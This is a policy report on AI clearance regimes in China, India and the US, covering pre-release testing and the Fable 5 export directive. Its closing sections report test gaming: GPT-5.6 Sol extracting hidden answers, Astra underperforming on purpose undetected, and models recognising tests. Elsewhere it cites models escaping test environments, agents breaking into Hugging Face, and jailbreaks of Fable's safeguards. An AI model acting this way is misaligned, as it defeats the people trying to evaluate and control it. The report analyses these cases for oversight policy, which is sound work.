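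A public chatbot needs clearance if it can sway public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators interpret this broadly enough to include general chatbots. The company carries out a security assessment and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, banned keywords and an account of its training data. The provincial office checks the application and passes it to the national office, which gives the service a filing number if satisfied.

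If the company had built its chatbot on another developer's filed model, it would only have to register with the local office. In both cases it must show users the model's name and number.

In practice, Chinese officials can refuse a filing, although the Chinese term, *bei'an*, suggests that a company merely informs the authorities. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that inspectors had come to its office and failed its model for reasons that weren't clear. The company asked its competitors what to change and passed on the second attempt, after months. The Measures set no deadline for the decision, and Chinese law firms tend to tell clients to expect a wait of several months. A developer can't release its chatbot while it waits, so for public chatbots the filing works as a licence.

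### The question banks

The current test standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but its introduction states that it supports the filing system, so applicants have little reason to ignore it. The drafters included a research institute of the police ministry, several universities, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

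Before testing, the company writes three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The first has at least 2,000 questions that might draw out unacceptable content. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly.

| What the testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
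|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
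| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

A chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers to the 1,000 risky questions and still pass. The last test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so the model must be able to discuss politics in a way officials accept.

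An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism and promoting terrorism, obscenity or false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as breaches of copyright or trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, which matter mainly in sensitive uses such as medical advice. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions for each of the 17 types in the first two groups, or 850 in total, and at least 20 for each of the other 14, or 280 in total.

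No type in the 2025 standard is specific to cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A question about making a virus might fall under "endangering national security", but a tester would judge whether the answer contains forbidden content. The tests don't measure whether the model could help a beginner succeed in a laboratory or take over a network by itself. The February 2024 technical document that preceded the standard told providers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for help with malware and biological or chemical weapons, but the standard has no such passage.

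This emphasis follows from the purpose of the rules. Zou writes in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the Measures deal particularly with the safety and security of information content. The Chinese government already controls newspapers and social media, so it had an obvious reason to start with content.

### More than a thousand clearances

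By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In those two months, 133 services completed the filing and 224 applications completed the registration. The new filings included three services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human companionship.

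New filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to 66 or 67 a month in the autumn of 2026. The 2025 figure comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which reports 446 for the year. These figures count services rather than models or companies, and one company can file several, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. The published notices also omit the number of applicants who failed or gave up, so nobody outside the government can calculate a refusal rate.

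Officials can process so many services partly because the tests take little work. For a text chatbot, the samples in the table that people have to read total 5,600 items, which one person could read in about 47 hours at 30 seconds each. UK AISI's Zero Energy network, by contrast, took five months to build. If the CAC tested every service for hacking ability with that much care, it could hardly clear two a day. Many services have modest abilities and wouldn't need such testing, but the present system has no separate route for the few models at the frontier.

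### Severe risks

Chinese policy on severe risks has developed mostly outside the filing system. The country's AI safety framework, a guidance document, recognises that advanced AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final decision.

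China is also drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the first in the world. Depending on what it requires, it could bring loss of control into official testing for the first time. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes a less ambitious state-led project, a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false statements by models.

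Chinese officials have become more openly worried since the summer's American incidents. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He wants a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

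Chinese models also pose this danger. In August, researchers reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had bypassed the restrictions of a UK AISI test environment. The Measures exempt the research stage, when such an escape is most likely to happen, so Chinese developers face the same regulatory gap as European ones.

### When a developer publishes the weights

The standard defines a provider as someone who offers AI generation through an interactive or programmable interface. If the Hangzhou company only uploaded its weights to a website, it would have a good argument that it wasn't providing a service. Another company that used the weights for a public chatbot in China would have to file, but a user who was abroad or ran the model privately would not. The clearance system therefore barely applies to publishing weights, which is the only kind of release that can't be reversed.

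Export controls may fill some of this gap. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a large model's core technology, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

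- Its training took at least 10^26 operations, a level that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in a mainstream evaluation, which could be of overall performance, safety, training efficiency or even the number of requests it receives.

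The third condition could cover many models, because rankings differ and the draft doesn't specify which ranking to use. The second condition is easier to apply but also easier to avoid, since developers choose how many parameters their models have.

China's draft export controls would grant automatic licences to open-source releases and exempt technology already in the public domain, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through a website or a programming interface. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence to export AI tools for finding software flaws. These two provisions are the closest Chinese rules come to controlling dangerous cyber capability, but they apply to exports and don't require testing what a general model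 can do.

Companies had to begin registering exports immediately, while the ministries were still taking comments. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration included models it had not yet released, as reported in Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

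An automatic licence granted in days leaves no time for a safety evaluation. But the government would know about a powerful open-weight model before it was published and would have a legal procedure it could make stricter.

### Arguments over the Chinese system

Chinese officials present clearance as a way to support the industry, and the regulator's notices describe the filings as promoting both innovation and orderly use. The market's growth gives this claim some support, as more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026. A state media account similarly defended the export rules as an attempt to "define boundaries rather than simply restrict" exports. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that China's regulation of AI looks strict but is often lenient in practice, because the government wants its companies to succeed.

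The system has other advantages. The pass marks are public, whereas the threshold American developers face under Executive Order 14409 is classified. The scope is also fairly narrow, so researchers can train and test models without permission. Open-weight models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used a Chinese one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful.

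The most serious objection is that a licence to speak to the public gives the state a means of censorship, and the standard makes that use explicit. The advocacy group Human Rights in China objects in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements are becoming part of the design of AI systems. A democratic government could copy the procedure without the list of forbidden content, but it would still need safeguards to stop a later government from banning more content.

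The system also struggles to control the risks it does cover. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. In December 2026 the police ministry's cyber bureau published the results of a year spent inspecting filed and registered services. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Over 200 services had not complied with the national scheme for protecting computer systems. Inspectors also found weak passwords, and models that attackers could trick into revealing personal data or login keys.

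Inspectors may have picked companies they already suspected, so the 60% may not hold for the whole industry. But the bureau concluded that most operators concentrate on reducing wrong outputs from their models and neglect the security of the systems around them. This focus was a sensible response to the test the companies had to pass. The bureau added that filing is required to enter the market but doesn't prove that a service is safe.

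Officials also still have to police the market after clearance. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the combined total of filed services and registered applications in October, although many of the products may have been small and may have broken rules other than the filing requirement.

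### India's two-week permission rule

India's attempt also began with political content. In February 2024, weeks before a general election, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and the chatbot replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, accused Google of breaking Indian law.

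On 1 March the ministry sent an advisory to internet platforms. Anyone offering an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to Indian users would need the government's explicit permission and have to label the model's answers as possibly wrong. Platforms also had to make sure their AI didn't discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. The ministry wanted them to comply immediately and report back within 15 days.

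Founders and investors objected within days. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India. Pratik Desai, who was building an AI assistant for Indian farmers, said he had been a fool to think he could bring the technology to them. On 4 March Chandrasekhar explained that only large platforms needed permission and that start-ups were exempt, but the advisory had made no such distinction. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that still required labels but no longer required permission or a report.

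The scope of India's requirement was a large part of the problem. Every language model makes mistakes, so a cautious lawyer could consider all of them unreliable, and a company had no way of showing that its model had become reliable enough. The Chinese Measures also have a vague trigger, but they exempt research and internal use, and the later standard specifies what to test.

The legal basis was also weak. The ministry relied on India's Information Technology Act and the rules under it, which protect platforms that take reasonable care from liability for what users post. Those rules don't mention a licence for AI models, and critics doubted that an advisory could create one. Chandrasekhar described the advisory as advice, even though it warned of penalties. A company that ignored it might have won in court, but a large platform with other business before the government had good reason to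 comply.

India also hadn't prepared to handle the applications. The advisory named no testing body, gave no criteria and set no deadline for an answer, so officials would have had to invent a procedure after companies applied. In China, applicants waited months even though the government had provincial offices and had been registering recommendation algorithms for more than a year before it began clearing chatbots.

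India has since moved away from prior permission. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 conclude that the country doesn't need a separate AI law for now, and one of their seven principles puts innovation ahead of restraint. They rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments by companies and a national database of AI incidents. A new governance group would coordinate policy across ministries. India's AI Safety Institute would do research and testing, but the guidelines give it no power to hold back a model. Binding rules introduced in February 2026 require platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, but a developer can still release a new model without asking the government.

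## Whether developers cooperate without compulsion

India's guidelines rely partly on voluntary commitments by companies, as American and British policy does. Supporters say developers take part because it serves their interests. Critics say developers keep their promises only until doing so becomes burdensome, or only because the government can hurt them. If the supporters are right, companies should keep cooperating even when it is burdensome and nobody is threatening them.

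### The record of promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what the companies' models can and can't do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, using detailed criteria for each of the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

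A zero here means that a company had published nothing that earned credit. It may still guard its weights well, so the scores are better evidence of silence than of broken promises. The White House commitments allowed this silence, but they offer little reassurance if nobody can check whether companies are keeping them.

The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. Each company was supposed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025.

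Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, then graded those 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the highest-scoring framework left out things a competitor was already doing. SaferAI's standard is demanding for such a young industry, but most frameworks didn't say at what level of ability the company would stop development. The promise to stop was the most important part of the Seoul agreement, and it means little if companies don't specify that level.

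Individual releases provide more direct evidence. At an earlier summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the British institute access. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

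Criticism may have had some effect, since Google and xAI both eventually supplied the missing documents, but people were already using the models by then. OpenAI's explanation suggests another weakness in that a company bound only by its own promise can decide which models the promise covers.

Anthropic made the clearest retreat. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but a new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The change took effect on the day its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model that might have tested the pledge, though the timing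 may be a coincidence.

### When waiting pays

A numerical example makes Anthropic's reasoning easier to judge. Suppose two developers have finished similar models, and each can release now or wait a month for outside tests. The figures below are invented profits, in hundreds of millions of dollars.

| What the developers do | Early release carries no penalty | Customers punish a developer that releases early while its rival waits | The state fines every early release |
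|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 8 each | 8 each | 8 each |
| One waits, the other releases | 3 for the one that waits, 10 for the other | 3 for the one that waits, 7 for the other | 3 for the one that waits, 7 for the other |
| Both release | 5 each | 5 each | 2 each |

If early release carries no penalty, each developer does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. It earns 10 instead of 8 if the rival waits, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival releases early. Both therefore release early and earn 5, although each would earn 8 if both waited.

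If customers punish a developer that rushes while its rival is careful, neither developer gains by breaking an agreement to wait, because the payoff is 7 for breaking it and 8 for keeping it. But a developer that expects its rival to release will release too, since the payoff is then 5 for releasing and 3 for waiting. Both will keep waiting only while each trusts the other to do so, and a third company with no reputation to lose could end the agreement.

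With a fine of 3 for every early release, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does. The state can achieve this without a licensing system, as long as the penalty is large enough and developers expect to pay it.

A lead also reduces what a careful developer loses by waiting. A rival three months behind, for example, has nothing comparable to release during the month of testing. Anthropic's revised policy follows this logic, which also implies that the public should expect less restraint when the race is close.

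### Restraint without an order

Anthropic voluntarily kept Mythos Preview off general sale six weeks after dropping its pledge and two months before Executive Order 14409. This is probably the best evidence for the supporters' view, although the company had a lead at the time and so had less to lose by waiting.

A later example is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. No order to withhold it is publicly known. OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks in August to strengthen its controls, according to its own *Path to Astra*. It kept developing such models, though, and by December UK AISI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

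This restraint was probably not free of pressure. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Senator Hawley had opened an inquiry into the company. The government had also shown in June that it could take a model off the market within hours.

The developer also had a commercial reason for caution. Business customers don't want an agent that gets into other companies' systems, so GPT-6.1 Astra was a poor product as well as a dangerous one. A harder test of voluntary cooperation would be a model that works perfectly for nearly every buyer but occasionally helps a stranger with a biological weapon. Buyers would have no reason to complain, and the developer would lose sales by holding the model back.

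### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. According to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

It isn't clear whether the government had agreed to the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had announced the date several times and the government had not objected. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) says Axios reported that Anthropic had received approval to deploy Fable, but Axios' updated story doesn't contain that claim. Anthropic didn't need approval under a voluntary framework, so the difference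 between approval and a lack of objection has no legal effect, but it affects how surprising the next few days should have been.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios.

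Officials already had doubts about Anthropic. They had approved a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and the company later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

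According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, officials telephoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat to national security but no details. Several later summaries say the 90-minute deadline came with the written directive, but by this account it had expired before the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use the models. By about 10 p.m. they were offline for everyone.

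Administration officials described the day differently, saying they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and had used export controls as a last resort. David Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks also denied the order had any connection with the Pentagon's earlier dispute with the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

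The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable had identified a number of software flaws and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's reaction was far out of proportion. Her view deserves some weight, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave her the report, so neither the tests nor her view is fully independent.

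Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The permission covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and customers regained access to Fable the next day.

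Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the shutdown lasted 18 days, which fits the lifting of the controls, while De Mooy counts 19, which fits the return of access.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old safeguards did. According to Anthropic, the government's own specialists at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

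Anthropic promised officials early access to its models, access to its safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued existing work, but the company described other parts as new. The promises may prove useful, but Anthropic announced them on the day it got its product back, so they are poor evidence that developers cooperate voluntarily.

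### What the law allowed

The directive was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had not previously used one against all foreigners worldwide.

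The letter's grounds fit its purpose poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. Lutnick didn't explain which military intelligence uses he meant, and Gizmodo points out that he didn't mention cybersecurity. The letter also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

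A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. As in the Bernstein case, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. But a Fable user only sends questions and receives answers, and never sees the weights or the code. The bureau has said that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. On that reading, the department had no authority over foreign users in the United States.

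The government could reply that giving a foreign company access to a model amounts to releasing it, because the company can copy the model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States doesn't cover ordinary finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from one to its source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a better argument for the government. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build cyberattack tools. That might justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would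 have had little reason to do if existing law clearly covered such access.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. A few days later, Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The published wording seems to have weakened the government's case.

Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. The letter explained how to apply for a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobedience, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* allows appeals against administrative actions, but they go to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler. Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the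 law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers. Legion, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June because its staff in Canada had lost access to the models. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No court decided whether the directive was lawful.

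A legally doubtful power can still be very effective if companies can't wait for a court to rule on it. Anthropic itself didn't sue over the directive. A lawsuit could have taken longer than the negotiations, and the company's best product would probably have stayed offline in the meantime. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, another law firm, stresses that the order worked quickly, with no administrative process and no time for litigation.

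### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but objected that it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

The restriction lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy. Nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. OpenAI was therefore in a weaker position than an applicant with a statutory deadline, although it did not suddenly lose a product already on sale.

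Officials don't appear to have issued a formal order this time. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to its competitor. The request came within three weeks of the Fable shutdown, and OpenAI disliked the process enough to object in public. In terms of the payoff table, the government had lowered the payoff from early release without passing a law. OpenAI may also have thought a short delay was reasonable, since Anthropic had chosen a similar limited release for Mythos Preview without being asked.

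### Licensing under another name

The day after the shutdown, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and added that companies would not dare to cross the White House. The R Street Institute described the directive as the mandatory approval that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed, applied "with even less process than the voluntary framework it replaced". Mondaq calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'", and in October Conner still described the system as licensing.

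Their argument doesn't depend on the wording of the order. The government can remove a model within hours, on grounds it doesn't have to publish, and it has done so to a company that had taken part in testing before release. A sensible developer will therefore ask what officials want before launching anything similar, and wait for an answer. The developer is then seeking permission without the published standard, written reasons and independent appeal that a good licensing law would provide.

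The administration says that review remains voluntary and that Fable was a separate emergency. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the government acted against one dangerous product whose maker wouldn't fix it, and every other developer remained free to release its models.

The same official weakened this defence by adding that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration first. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Both remarks describe a system in which the most capable models need government permission.

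The critics' label is still too broad. Fable went on sale without a licence, and the government had to act to remove it. For the 18 days the directive was in force, two models did literally need a licence, at least for foreign users. For everyone else, the American system looks more like a power to block models, exercised on secret grounds, combined with a review that leading developers have good reason to accept.

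Voluntary testing gives developers less protection than a licence would. A licence normally protects its holder until the authority finds a reason to revoke it. Anthropic had submitted Fable to government testers before the launch, but this did not protect it from the directive three days later. If other companies conclude that early cooperation doesn't benefit them, the directive may have damaged the voluntary system it appeared to strengthen.

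### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence that the framework is voluntary would be a developer refusing review without being penalised. The evidence would be strong if a developer with a model above the classified threshold declined the review, released on schedule, and then received no export control letter, lost no contract and faced no sudden investigation. The developer would have to be one that the administration dislikes, because leniency towards a friendly company could just as well be favouritism.

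Anthropic twice declined to submit models to UK AISI, and the British government still described the relationship as close, so cooperation with AISI seems to be voluntary.

The critics would have a much stronger case if officials punished a developer soon after it refused a review, with no new sign of danger. The Fable directive doesn't quite fit that description, because Anthropic had accepted testing but refused to withdraw a product after someone reported a flaw.

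Removing the threat would be another good test. A court might rule that remote access to a model isn't an export, or Congress might pass the FRONTIER Act, which would limit emergency restrictions to a defined procedure. If developers still gave officials their models a month early, the supporters would have been right about the developers' motives. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with NIST in 2024 are some evidence for this view, since they outlasted Biden's order and came well before the first use of export controls against a model. But those agreements didn't require either company to delay a release, so they show only that developers will accept testing when the burden is small.

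Outsiders may never learn that a company refused a review, since nobody has to announce reviews. If the yearly figures that De Mooy proposes also covered refusals and any restrictions that followed, Congress could check whether officials treat companies differently for refusing.

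## Whether a short review at release finds the danger in time

Voluntary review, reporting duties and licensing all depend on whether testers can recognise a dangerous model before the deadline. If a model clearly succeeds at a dangerous task once, that can prove it has the ability, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### What ten attempts can prove

If a model attacks a simulated network ten times in a test and fails every time, its true success rate could still be about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 20. The 26% figure is the one-sided 95% upper bound.

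Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, for an interval of about 26% to 88%. Even if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide could appear about a quarter of the time.

An attacker can also try more often than a tester. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten times in a ten-attempt test. A criminal who runs the same model 100 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

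Testers would need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper bound below 1%. GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardest network typically cost $429 each, so 299 similar runs would cost about $128,000. A government can afford that, but at 10 million tokens a run, the testers would also have to check about 3 billion tokens of transcripts.

Reviewers would have to leave most of the reading to AI, which isn't yet reliable at it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside investigators of the July break-in at Hugging Face had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

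### One model, three scores

Even with many runs, testers have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 programming tasks to estimate its time horizon at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it submitted trial solutions containing code designed to expose the hidden tests.

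METR (2026) published three estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. If a law required extra safeguards for models above 40 hours, the model would be exempt under the usual rule but covered under either alternative.

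Reasonable arguments support more than one rule. A model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring programming skill. A review of hacking ability is different because finding a weakness in the test system is itself a kind of hacking. Leaving out the disputed runs, which sounds neutral, left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

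METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the independent test could not have supported it alone.

A test can also become too easy to be useful. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

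### When a model recognises the test

In 2025, a team led by Joe Needham asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. That autumn, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from one automated set of safety checks. The figures for both models probably understate the present problem, because these models are much weaker than those of late 2026 and a model may recognise a test without saying so.

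Whether a model recognizes a test matters most when testers want to know how it behaves without supervision. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, trained the model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But they also found that awareness of being tested made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. Tests of ability are less vulnerable, since a model has to fail on purpose to distort the results, but OpenAI has found that Astra can do this undetected when pushed.

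A clean result is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassured METR, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR concluded that a traditional test before release can't determine whether such a model behaves better or just hides more, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

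### Changes after the test

A developer can release a model in September and give it a web browser, a longer memory or a new way of running code in October. Small gains from such tools compound over a long task. The attack in AISI's simulated company network has 32 steps. If a model had to get every step right and succeeded at each one 95% of the time, it would complete the whole attack about 19% of the time. If a new tool raised its success rate at each step to 99%, without any retraining, it would complete the attack about 72% of the time.

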